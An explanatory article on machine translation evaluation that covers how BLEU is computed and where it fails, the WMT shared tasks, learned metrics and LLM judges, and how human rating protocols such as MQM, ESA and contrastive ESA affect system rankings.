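# Evaluating machine translation beyond BLEU and a single test set

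## Machine translation, reference translations and automatic scores

Machine translation is the use of a computer program to convert text from one human language into another. The program, or translation system, takes a source text, such as a Czech news article, and produces a text in a target language, such as German. Early systems used dictionaries and grammar rules written by linguists. Later systems learned statistical patterns from human translations, and most research systems now build on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text. None of these systems provides a reliable measure of its translation's quality.

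The obvious way to evaluate a translation is to ask people who know both languages, but this is slow. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, pointed out that human evaluations can take weeks or months, while developers change their systems daily and need to know which changes to keep. The evaluations can't be reused either, because a changed system produces different translations, which raters must judge again. Papineni and colleagues, then at IBM, proposed a program called BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") to stand in for human judges when developers need quick or frequent scores. It counts the word sequences that a system's output shares with human translations of the same text, and it lowers the score if the output is too short. A survey of 769 papers later found that, for many years, most papers on machine translation reported BLEU and no other score.

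### One sentence, many good translations

Unlike a sum, a sentence has no single correct answer that a program can check a translation against. Papineni and colleagues printed three human translations of one Chinese sentence about the army and the Communist Party. They include the phrases "the military will forever heed Party commands", "the military forces always being under the command of the Party" and "the army always to heed the directions of the party". A reader can see that all three have the same meaning, but a program that compares their wording finds mostly differences.

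In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to count how many translations a sentence has. They took 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words, and had annotators build the English versions from small pieces. For a phrase meaning "prime minister", an annotator would enter "PM", "head of government", "premier" and so on, then combine such sets into larger phrases until they covered the whole sentence. This took two to two and a half hours per sentence. Each choice multiplies the number of versions, so a sentence with ten places where the translator can pick freely among five wordings has 5¹⁰ versions, nearly ten million. With all the annotators' work pooled, the median sentence had about 21 billion English versions for Arabic and 26 billion for Chinese.

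Some of those versions were bad English. Dreyer and Marcu showed three English speakers the ones closest to real human and machine translations, and 90 percent were accepted as grammatical by at least one speaker. More surprisingly, the billions of versions often didn't include human translations that other people had made independently. Turning one of these translations into the nearest version in the set took edits equal to 19 percent of its length for Arabic and 34 percent for Chinese. About half of those edits were trivial, such as an optional "the" or "this" in place of "that".

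A metric that compares a system's output with one human translation, or even four, compares it with a tiny sample of the acceptable translations. Dreyer and Marcu considered this the main weakness of the metrics of their day. They thought BLEU and similar metrics measured the distance to the human translations correctly but had too few of them.

### What goes into an automatic score

*Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) reports on the first evaluation in the yearly series that became the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Its set-up has all the parts of a standard automatic evaluation.

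A test set is a collection of source texts, usually with human translations, that developers use to score a system and keep out of its training data. Koehn and Monz drew 2,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings for the last quarter of 2000, a period they had left out of the training data.

They also gave the competing teams two sets of 2,000 sentences for use during development. Developers translate a development set repeatedly, adjusting the system and keeping whatever raises the score. After enough rounds, the system fits the quirks of those sentences and its score on them is too inflated to report, so developers don't use the test set until the end. The two kinds of set differ only in how they are used, and a text can serve as one and later as the other. For example, WMT's *Eleventh Conference on Machine Translation* (2026) recommends the test sets of past years as development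 data.

A segment is the unit that a system translates and that a rater or a metric scores. In 2006 it was a sentence, but by 2025 it was one or more paragraphs, with a target of around 100 words. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) explain that they supplied whole documents with their paragraphs intact to evaluate each translation in its full context.

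A reference translation, or reference, is a human translation of the test text that a metric compares with the system's output. Koehn and Monz had one per sentence. *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2008) reports that having 90 news articles translated among six languages for the 2008 evaluation cost about 17,200 euros, a little over ten US cents a word. A reference is also not always the best translation available. Kocmi and colleagues found that in 2025 human raters put the reference in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, which is a problem for any method that treats closeness to the reference as quality. For 2026 the organisers planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. Where the metrics task offered a substitute, it was machine output that people had corrected or that a program had selected and reviewed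 (WMT, 2026).

A metric, finally, is a program that gives a translation a quality score. There are three families of them:

- Overlap metrics, such as BLEU, count the words or characters that the output has in common with a reference.
- Learned metrics, such as COMET, are neural models that researchers train on past human ratings to predict how people would rate a new translation.
- LLM judges are large language models that receive a written instruction to score a translation, mark its errors or choose the better of two.

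Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, gave their model a short instruction to act as an expert and impartial bilingual evaluator, compare two translations of the same source, and ignore their order and length. Some learned metrics and LLM judges assess a translation using only the source text, without a reference, an approach called quality estimation. Overlap metrics cannot do this because they count matches between the translation and a reference.

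No family of metrics has displaced the others. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found that large LLMs were strong at scoring whole systems, while older reference-based metrics did better on single segments.

Researchers test automatic metrics against human judgement. They collect ratings from people, run the metric on the same translations, and measure how far the two agree. In 2008, Callison-Burch and colleagues treated the human evaluation as primary and used it to validate the automatic metrics. Collecting good ratings takes skill because raters get tired and disagree with one another, but when a metric departs from careful human ratings, the field has no higher standard that could show the metric is right.

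### WMT

Much of the evidence about metrics comes from WMT, which began as a workshop in New York in 2006 and has met every year since. According to *The Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025), it was a workshop for ten years and became a conference in 2016. The eleventh conference took place in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026.

It centres on shared tasks, which are competitions on common data. In the translation task, the organisers release source texts that the teams have not seen. Each team runs its system on them and returns the output within a fixed time (two weeks in 2026). The organisers add translations from commercial services and well-known language models, and then people rate the results.

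In 2006, fourteen teams translated between English and French, German or Spanish. Koehn and Monz had no money to pay raters, so they asked the participants to rate systems from other institutions. The participants and other volunteers contributed about 180 hours of work. Twenty years later, the human evaluation covered 48 systems. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) counted 102,060 rated items in the published data, in which raters had marked more than half a million errors.

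Since 2008 WMT has also run a shared task for metrics, which uses the output of its translation task. WMT's *Shared Task* (2008) set out the procedure. The organisers gave metric developers the source texts, the references and all the competing systems' translations. The developers ran their metrics and returned rankings of the systems, the individual sentences, or both. Once the human evaluation was complete, the organisers calculated how well each metric's rankings correlated with it. The 2026 task worked on the same principle.

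The arrangement gives outsiders translations of the same texts by dozens of systems, along with human ratings of those translations. They could hardly afford to produce this data themselves.

### A failing metric and a failing test set

When system A scores higher than system B on a test set, a reader who concludes that A is the better translator assumes that the score tracks translation quality and that the test text resembles the text the system will translate next. Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

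A metric that counts the words a translation shares with a reference can score a wrong translation above a correct one. In an invented example, the reference translation of a German railway notice is "The train was cancelled because of snow". System A produces "The train was not cancelled because of snow", and System B produces "Owing to snowfall, the service did not run". The metric scores A higher because A contains every word of the reference, even though the added "not" reverses the meaning. B is correct but shares only the word "the" with the reference.

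Even with a perfect metric, testing on the wrong kind of text can lead to choosing the wrong system. Suppose a hospital wants to translate discharge letters and picks the system that scores best on newspaper articles. That system does translate newspapers best, but discharge letters are full of abbreviations and drug names, and a lower-scoring system would have made fewer mistakes on those. To discover this, the hospital would have needed to test the systems on text like its discharge letters.

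Both failures appeared in the first WMT evaluation. Koehn and Monz trained their competitors' baseline on parliamentary proceedings and tested on more proceedings, but late in the evaluation they added a surprise test set of 1,064 sentences from newspaper-style editorials. One of the seven English-to-French systems came from the company Systran. It used hand-written rules and had not been tuned to parliamentary text. The table gives its BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, and its human ratings for adequacy, meaning how much of the source's meaning the translation keeps, on both kinds of text.

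| Test text | Systran's BLEU | BLEU of the other six | Systran's place by BLEU | Systran's place by human adequacy ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parliament | 25.07 | 31.42 to 31.92 | 7th of 7 | 4th of 7 |
| Editorials | 25.31 | 22.79 to 23.66 | 1st of 7 | 1st of 7 |

On the parliamentary text, BLEU wrongly ranked Systran last, by more than six points. Human raters put it in the middle of the field and could not reliably separate it from most of the other systems. Koehn and Monz suspected that BLEU rewards the exact jargon of the reference, which systems trained on parliamentary proceedings had picked up, and gives no credit for synonyms that a human reader would accept.

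When the test text changed from parliamentary text to editorials, the human ranking changed too, and Systran rose from the middle to a clear first place. Even flawless raters who had seen only the parliamentary text would have given no hint that Systran was the best choice for editorials.

Changing the text does not make BLEU agree with human raters, though. When the makers of the same systems translated editorials in the other direction, from French into English, human raters again placed Systran among the best, but BLEU scored it below all but one of the statistical systems. Koehn and Monz therefore doubted that jargon was the whole explanation.

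A single BLEU score on a single test set is exposed to both failures, and readers cannot detect either from the score alone. Newer metrics and newer texts have not removed the problem. The WMT25 organisers collected recent source texts to limit overlap with training data, and they first published a ranking based on automatic metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations, and said that a human evaluation would replace it. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Kocmi and colleagues reported that human raters then placed it considerably lower than the top systems. WMT announced that it would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking for 2026.

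## How BLEU is computed and what it leaves out

Computing BLEU takes only counting and a little arithmetic, so a reader can score one sentence by hand and see what raises or lowers the score.

### The formula

The program splits the output and the references into tokens, which are words and punctuation marks. It then lists the output's n-grams, meaning every run of n tokens, for n from 1 to 4. The phrase "the plane landed safely" has four 1-grams, three 2-grams ("the plane", "plane landed" and "landed safely"), two 3-grams and one 4-gram. For each length, the precision is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference.

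A plain count of matching words would reward repetition. Papineni and colleagues gave the example of an output that repeats "the" seven times, with "The cat is on the mat" as a reference. All seven words occur in the reference, so the plain precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips each n-gram's count at the most times it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the precision falls to 2/7.

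The program then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions by multiplying them and taking the fourth root. If any precision is zero, the score is zero.

Precision alone would favour very short output. The two words "the cat" contain no error, and every n-gram in them matches, but they leave out most of the sentence. BLEU handles this with a brevity penalty (BP), a factor that lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference. The full formula is:

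BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here p₁ to p₄ are the clipped precisions, c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. If there are several references, r is the length of the one closest in length to the output. If the output is half as long as the reference, the penalty multiplies the score by 0.37. Overlong output needs no separate penalty, because the extra words already lower the precisions. The result lies between 0 and 1, and most papers multiply it by 100 and report BLEU points.

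For a whole test set, the program divides the total number of matches across all segments by the total number of n-grams, instead of averaging the segments' scores. For example, if a five-word headline has five matching words and a 45-word sentence has nine, the average of the two precisions is 0.6, but the pooled precision is 14/50, or 0.28, because the long sentence supplies most of the words. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, found only one paper out of 345 that averaged BLEU over segments. Pooling also avoids many zero scores, because a single sentence often has no matching 4-gram, which hardly ever happens with a whole test set.

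Papineni and colleagues claimed that BLEU was inexpensive, worked for any language and agreed closely with human judgement. They expected its errors on individual sentences to average out over a large text, and did not claim that it could judge a single sentence. Their main test used about 500 Chinese sentences from news stories, which three commercial systems and two people had translated into English. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rated the five translations of 50 of these sentences. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each correlation was calculated from five points, one for each system or human translator, and the two humans scored far above the machines.

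### A worked example

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) examines a sentence about a prisoner called Orejuela from a 2005 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The system's output was "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." In one of the four reference translations, Orejuela is "led to the American plane which will take him to Miami, Florida".

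The output has 18 tokens. The counts below ignore capital letters.

| n-gram length | n-grams in the output | Matches | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |

Three tokens in the output don't count as matches. The words "when" and "taken" occur in no reference, and the output has two commas where no reference has more than one, so clipping counts only one of them. The three matching 4-grams are "to the American plane", "to Miami, Florida" and "Miami, Florida" with its full stop.

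The geometric mean of the four precisions is 0.418. The references have 20, 18, 22 and 22 tokens, and the closest is the same length as the output. The brevity penalty is therefore e⁰, or 1, and the score stays at 0.418, or 41.8 points.

If the evaluators had only the 20-token reference, the precisions would stay the same, because every match in the table also occurs in that reference. But the brevity penalty would fall to 0.895, lowering the score for the same output by more than four points, to 37.4.

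The sentence is poor because it omits Orejuela's name and the verb in "will take him to Miami". BLEU gives these omissions no special weight.

### Scrambled sentences with the same score

Callison-Burch and colleagues used the example to argue that BLEU accepts far too much variation. The output can be cut between the two words of any 2-gram that matches no reference without losing credit. In the Orejuela sentence, these cuts leave eight pieces, including "he was", "which will" and "to the American plane". The pieces can be put in any order without lowering the score, since every matching n-gram lies inside a piece. One reordering, which begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm", scores at least as well as the original. Eight pieces have 8!, or 40,320, possible orders. In general, an output of k tokens with b matching 2-grams has (k − b)! possible orders. Some sentences from one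 of the best-scoring systems in the NIST evaluation had more than 10⁷³.

Substituting words produces still more strings with the same score, because the score depends on how many n-grams match, not on which ones. Callison-Burch and colleagues drew other n-grams from the four references until they had the same number of matches, and got a string that starts "was being led to the calm as he was would take carry him". Their printed version is one token short, but adding any word that matches nothing makes up the difference. Words that match nothing can also be replaced without changing the score, so "when" and "taken" could become "black" and "helicopters".

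The closer output is to a reference, the fewer ways it can be reordered without lowering its BLEU score, and an exact copy of a reference has only one order that keeps the score. Current systems also write fluent sentences, so scrambled word order is no longer the main concern. Word substitution is still a problem because BLEU counts both a good synonym and a serious mistranslation as words without a match.

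The 2005 evaluation showed that the problem could affect a real ranking. Two judges scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for adequacy and again for fluency. Of seven Arabic-to-English entries, the one the judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. The following figures, for one sentence from that entry and one from the entry ranked second by BLEU, show how this could happen.

| Entry | Matches for n = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Adequacy | Fluency |
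| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second by BLEU | 27, 20, 15, 10 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Sixth by BLEU, first by human judgement | 24, 19, 15, 12 | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 |

In the reference translation, an Iranian named Kharazi would boycott a conference. The entry the judges preferred had "will not attend", which is correct but earns little credit under BLEU. The other entry left out the boycott.

With all seven entries included, BLEU explained 14 percent of the variation in adequacy and almost none of the variation in fluency. Without the misranked entry, it explained 87 and 74 percent. English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six came from statistical systems trained on the same data, most of them tuned to raise BLEU. So the evidence against BLEU here depends on one partly human entry, whose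 system description Callison-Burch had written.

Callison-Burch and colleagues then compared two fully automatic systems. One was Systran, the system with hand-written rules that BLEU also underrated at WMT in 2006. The other was a statistical system, which they trained on just enough text to give it a slightly higher BLEU score than Systran's. Three judges rated each system's English translations of 300 French sentences, and rated Systran much higher than its BLEU score would suggest. Both results fit the explanation that BLEU worked tolerably well among systems of one kind and failed when a different kind joined the comparison.

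### A reversed meaning

BLEU can score a translation that reverses the meaning far above a correct paraphrase, as in the example of the cancelled train. In another invented example, the reference is "The committee approved the plan for a new bridge."

- "The committee rejected the plan for a new bridge" scores 71 points.
- "The panel backed the proposal to build a new bridge" scores 26 points.

The first has one wrong word out of nine, and every n-gram without that word matches. The second is a fair translation but shares little more than "a new bridge" with the reference.

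In languages with more inflection than English, one valid word choice can lower the BLEU score even more. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes a valid French translation that used a synonym of a different grammatical gender. The words after it had to take different endings to agree with it, which left very few matches with the reference.

In *Beyond BLEU*, Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on PAWS-X, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words. In some pairs the two sentences mean the same thing, and in others a swap has changed the meaning. Given a random pair of each kind, a useful metric should score the pair with the same meaning higher. BLEU did so 61 percent of the time, averaged over seven languages, where chance would give 50 percent. A metric that asks a language model questions about the content reached 83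 percent. PAWS-X is deliberately hard for metrics that count words, so the 61 percent doesn't show how well BLEU works on ordinary output.

In one set of paraphrased WMT references, BLEU scores for translations with the same meaning but different wording typically varied by 7.7 points. The average gap between those scores and the scores for translations of a different sentence was only 16.5 points.

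### Common words, human translators and one repeated sentence

BLEU counts every match equally, so the most frequent words contribute the most. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) tested this on image captions, which researchers also score with BLEU. They treated one set of human captions as a system's output and damaged it in several ways.

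| Change to the captions | BLEU before | BLEU after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every "people" becomes a placeholder | 19.95 | 19.53 |
| Every "woman" becomes "man" | 19.96 | 19.63 |
| Every "a" becomes a placeholder | 19.95 | 9.20 |
| As many content words, chosen at random, become placeholders | 19.95 | 13.63 |

A system that refers to every woman as a man would lose a third of a BLEU point, which a developer would probably overlook. Dropping the article "a" lowers the score more than dropping the same number of content words, such as nouns and verbs.

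Ranum and colleagues found a similar bias in sign language translation, where a system turns video of a person signing into written text. Words such as articles and prepositions, many of which have no counterpart in the signing, accounted for 37 percent of the BLEU score. When the researchers blacked out both of the signer's hands, three of six systems kept at least 80 percent of their score on a German test set. BLEU is computed without the source, so it doesn't distinguish a translation from a good guess at what such texts usually contain. The sign language test sets are small and narrow, which makes guessing easier than it would be on varied news text.

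A measure of translation quality should give human translations high scores. Caglayan and colleagues tested whether BLEU does this, using 1,357 Chinese sentences that each had four English reference translations. They scored each human translation against the other three, then scored Google Translate against the same sets of three. The human translations averaged 38.2 points and Google Translate 41.8. The experiment doesn't show that Google's translations were better, and Caglayan and colleagues advise against using such scores to claim that a machine has matched human translators.

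They searched the training data for the sentence that would score best, then gave it as the answer to every item in a test set. For a set of video clips, "A man is playing" scored 30.6 points, compared with 47.9 for a leading captioning system. In a dialogue test, replying "Where do you want to go?" every time scored 3.8 points, compared with 4.5 for a trained baseline.

Neither of those is a translation task, and the video set is unusually easy to exploit because its clips have up to 41 reference captions each, which gives a common phrase many chances to match. Translation test sets mostly have one reference per segment and far more varied content. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on translation data in *Languages Still Left Behind*. They submitted only the names from each source sentence, followed by the word "dummy" fifty times to avoid the brevity penalty. These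 outputs scored 0.29 on average, apparently on the scale from 0 to 100. They regard any score above zero as a flaw, but 0.29 is too low to be mistaken for the score of a working system.

### Many procedures called BLEU

The formula leaves several choices open, and they change the result. The Orejuela sentence shows how much, though a single sentence exaggerates the effect.

| Settings | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
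| Four references, capital letters ignored, punctuation split from words | 41.8 |
| The same, but capital letters count | 40.1 |
| The same as the first row, but with only the 20-token reference | 37.4 |
| The same as the first row, but punctuation stays attached to words | 0, or 21 with smoothing |

The last row depends on tokenisation, the rule for splitting text into tokens. If "plane," is one token, comma included, it no longer matches "plane", and the output has no matching 4-gram. Smoothing replaces a zero count like this with a small number. In the common version that Taguchi and colleagues describe, the first n-gram length without a match counts as half a match, the next as a quarter, and so on.

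*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) measured how much these choices change a real system's score. Post took one online service's output for twelve language directions from WMT 2017 and processed the output and references in three common ways. The same translations received scores that differed by about one point on average, and by as much as 1.8 points for German to English. Ignoring capital letters typically added up to about another point. Adding a second reference for English to Finnish raised the score from 22.04 to 25.25.

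Some of the differences come from mistakes. Older systems often replaced rare words with a placeholder, and a researcher who ran the references through the same program would create false matches between placeholders. Post simulated this for English to Finnish, and the score rose from 22.2 to 25.4. The name of a test set may also be ambiguous. WMT's 2014 English-to-German set has two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, and many researchers didn't say which they had used.

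Shifts of this size are often larger than the improvement a paper reports. Readers could correct for them if papers gave the settings, but Post could not determine the exact settings for four of the seven influential papers he examined. One of those four introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models.

Post's remedy was a program called SacreBLEU, which takes ordinary untokenised text and applies its own tokenisation to both the output and the references. It also downloads standard test sets, so that users need not handle the references themselves. Along with the score it prints a signature, a short line that records the settings. A typical one has these fields:

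| Field | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| nrefs:1 | One reference per segment |
| case:mixed | Capital letters count |
| eff:no | All four n-gram lengths enter the score, even those without matches |
| tok:13a | The standard WMT tokeniser |
| smooth:exp | The smoothing that halves the credit at each zero |
| version:2.0.0 | The version of the program |

Two BLEU scores are comparable if their signatures agree and they come from the same test set. The signature in Post's paper included the test set's name, but the current documentation shows signatures without it, so authors have to name the test set separately. Researchers still report signatures. For example, *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) prints full signatures for BLEU and for chrF++, a related metric that also counts character sequences.

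A user can still choose the wrong tokeniser. The default relies largely on spaces, and Japanese is written without them. In an example from SacreBLEU's documentation, one Japanese translation scores 2.1 with the default tokeniser and 14.5 with one made for Japanese. SacreBLEU picks the right tokeniser if the user names the language pair, but it does not detect the language from the text.

### The case for BLEU

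BLEU takes very little compute. *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes a version that runs on graphics processors and scores each sentence while a model is still training, which would be impractical with a slow metric. By contrast, the question-answering metric from *Beyond BLEU* needs more than 20 minutes on a graphics card to prepare a test set and another two or three minutes for each system.

BLEU is also transparent and reproducible. Anyone can list the n-grams that matched, as in the Orejuela example, and anyone with the same files and signature will get the same score. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) points out that because nearly every paper reported BLEU for so long, the scores also form a record of the field's progress. It adds that BLEU is good at identifying poor translations and reliably detects large improvements. This is a fair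 claim about successive versions of one system, but the Systran results show that it does not hold across different kinds of system.

Callison-Burch and colleagues set similar limits on the use of BLEU. They approved of it for tracking broad changes to a single system, for comparing systems built in similar ways and, until a better metric was available, for tuning a system's settings. They advised against using it to compare very different systems, or to detect improvements that it does not measure well or that affect only a few sentences in the test set. A fix for mistranslated pronouns, for instance, could help readers a good deal but barely change the score.

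Finally, BLEU needs no training data, whereas a learned metric needs text in the language it evaluates and usually human ratings too. Cavalin and colleagues estimate that most of the progress with learned metrics has benefited the hundred or so languages with the most data, while almost 7,000 others lack even the minimum needed to train a translation system. Evaluators working in one of those languages can still compute BLEU if they have a few hundred reference translations and a suitable tokeniser.

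## How to check a metric against human judgement

A check on a metric can be no more reliable than the human scores it uses. Researchers have used several methods to produce those scores, and the choice of method can change which system ranks first.

### From a bare score to marked errors

The simplest method is direct assessment (DA). A rater reads the source and one translation and scores the translation from 0 to 100. This is quick, but nobody can tell from a score of 62 whether the rater disliked the style or noticed that a "not" was missing.

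Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) asks experts to mark each faulty stretch of text, called an error span, and to give it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. The experts don't give an overall score. A program calculates it from the errors, usually by this formula:

MQM score = 5 × (major errors) + (minor errors)

A translation with one major and three minor errors therefore scores 8, and a flawless one scores 0. Annotators need training to use the method. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, count 36 subcategories in the core version and about 200 in the full version, and complain that some overlap.

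Error Span Annotation (ESA) lies between the two. Raters mark errors as minor or major without naming a category, then give a score from 0 to 100. Only the score counts towards the ranking of systems. The marking is meant to make raters look for errors before scoring. WMT used ESA for most language pairs in 2025 and MQM for two, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese.

Kocmi and colleagues divided the 2025 ratings into tasks of about an hour and had each segment rated twice. To save money, raters worked only on the half of the test set where the systems' translations differed most, because near-identical translations give little evidence of which system is better. Everyone rating a given language pair also completed the same control task, which made it possible to compare the raters.

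How well a metric agrees with human rankings can depend on how each system's scores are averaged. In the 2026 data, a spoken document counted as one segment, while a software document could contribute 37. *In the Blind* compared two ways of averaging, using a set of machine-made references that raters had scored like any other system. These references ranked 13th of 44 systems when scores were averaged over segments, but 20th when they were averaged within each document first, because the references were weakest on speech. The same change moved machine translations corrected by people from eighth to second.

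### Several translations on one screen

In ordinary ESA, a rater sees one translation at a time. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) proposed showing several translations of the same document side by side. The rater then needs to read the source only once, and after finding a wrong name in one translation, knows to check it in the others. Contrastive ESA also limits scores to steps of five and describes each range more fully. For example, a translation that scores 85 or more needs little or no proofreading, and one that scores 45 to 60 is usable only after substantial revision.

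Zouhar and colleagues tested the method on 97 English segments from WMT 2025, each translated into Japanese by nine systems and one human translator. Professional translators rated the translations with one, two, three or four on the screen at a time. Two of the ten translations appeared twice, which showed how consistent each rater was.

| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between two raters' scores | Gap between one rater's two scores | Stability of the ranking |
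| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

The gaps are average differences in points for the same translation. Stability is how closely rankings from random parts of the data match the final ranking, where 1 means the same order. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen because it cut rating time by 31 percent and gave the smallest gap between different raters. But stability improved only slightly, and raters were no more consistent with themselves than when they saw one translation at a time.

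The 31 percent saving is relative to contrastive ESA with a single translation, not to the older ESA. A smaller test with four translations compared those two directly. Raters took longer with the new guidelines, 167 seconds per segment instead of 151, but they marked more errors, and the gap between raters shrank from 15.9 to 13.4 points. The ranking was equally stable under both. All these results come from one language pair.

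Showing translations together could also distort their scores. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation lost about half a point on average when a stronger one was on the screen, which is less than most of the gaps between systems. But the human translation came fifth of ten, a point behind third place, when raters saw one translation at a time. It came third when they saw three or four, and with three it was more than two points ahead of fourth place.

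WMT adopted the method for 2026, with three translations per screen, and changed which systems people rate. In 2025, a combination of automatic metrics chose about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation, so the metrics partly determined the data later used to test them. For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate every submission except obviously broken ones, and to save effort by sampling the weaker systems less often.

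The rating software described in Zouhar and Kocmi's *Pearmut* (2026) can choose which systems to rate next as ratings come in. It first collects a few ratings for every system, then picks systems with probability proportional to 1/rank, so the current leader comes up four times as often as the system in fourth place. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) tested such rules on ratings from past WMT evaluations. When ratings were spread evenly, the order of the middle and top systems kept changing until late because much of the rating effort went to weaker systems. Sampling by rank led to fewer mistakes in ranking the top systems.

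Giving good systems more ratings than poor ones biases the sample. *Pearmut* advises correcting for this before reporting results, for instance by giving more weight to ratings that were less likely to be collected. In tests of a metric on such data, the weaker systems' human scores are also likely to be less certain.

A new rating protocol makes scores from different years harder to compare. One of the 2026 tasks was to identify segments without errors, which requires a cut-off score. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, had only older ESA ratings for choosing a cut-off and could not know whether contrastive ESA would produce the same range of scores. They therefore preferred a set-up whose results changed little when the cut-off moved, even if another set-up did slightly better at its best cut-off.

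### How far raters agree

Kocmi and colleagues used the 2025 control tasks to measure agreement between raters. They calculated the Pearson correlation between each pair of raters' scores, where 1 means that the scores rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 means no linear relation. These are eight of the results for translation from English:

| Target language | Raters | Seconds per segment | Agreement |
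| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 40.3 | 0.96 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 96.8 | 0.85 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 62.0 | 0.69 |
| Ukrainian | 2 | 23.0 | 0.64 |
| Russian | 6 | 68.3 | 0.36 |
| Japanese | 40 | 89.2 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 39 | 96.2 | 0.23 |
| Maasai | 4 | 56.9 | 0.17 |

Neither the raters' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed. For Czech to German and English to Czech, a single person did all the rating, so there is no agreement figure.

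Three raters can agree closely and still be wrong, because they may all miss the same errors. Careful raters can also disagree. If nearly all the translations are good, the true differences are small and ordinary variation between raters hides them. This may partly explain the low agreement for Japanese and Chinese, for which the best systems averaged more than 90 points. Scores for Maasai clustered near the bottom of the scale, with an average of 11.5 for the best system. When agreement is low for any reason, a metric that fails to match the ratings may still be sound.

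Raters agree even less about where the errors are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared separate rounds of human annotation on a WMT test set from 2023. It measured the overlap between marked spans by F1, which is 1 when two annotators mark exactly the same text and 0 when their spans don't overlap. The best human result was 0.51. Four language models scored between 0.39 and 0.44 against the same human annotations. A model that scores 0.44 is therefore closer to human performance than it would be if human annotators agreed perfectly.

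### How the raters change the ranking

Popov and colleagues had translations from WMT 2024 rated again, more carefully. The sample was 497 English segments with eight Russian translations of each, seven by machines and one by a person. Thirteen professional translators rated them without time pressure under a new protocol, RATE (Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation). It has eleven error categories and five severity levels, and raters score accuracy (faithfulness to the source) and fluency separately. A second group, who knew both languages well but did not need a translation degree, rated the same texts with ordinary ESA.

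WMT's raters spent a median of 34 seconds on each translated segment and marked 0.65 errors per segment. The second group spent about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34, although the protocol was nearly the same. The professionals spent more than six minutes and marked 4.66. They found 90 percent of the errors that WMT's raters marked, while WMT's raters found only 21 percent of the errors the professionals marked.

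The systems' places depended on who did the rating and on what:

| System | WMT's ESA | Second group's ESA | RATE accuracy | RATE fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dubformer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unbabel-Tower70B | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Human translation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Yandex | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| ONLINE-G | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Llama3-70B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

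Much of the disagreement with WMT's order is noise in WMT's ratings. On this sample, those ratings separated the eight systems into only two clusters, one of which contained seven systems, so the order of the top seven means little. Scores from the second group of raters separated the systems into six clusters, and RATE's scores separated them into seven.

The same people gave the scores in the last two columns, so the difference between those columns has another cause. Claude 3.5 beat Yandex by more than eight points on accuracy but lost to it by four on fluency. A metric that ranks Claude 3.5 above Yandex therefore matches these experts' ranking on accuracy but not on fluency. Popov and colleagues argue that ESA and MQM both favour accuracy, because ESA raters are told to judge how much of the meaning survives and most major errors under MQM are errors of meaning.

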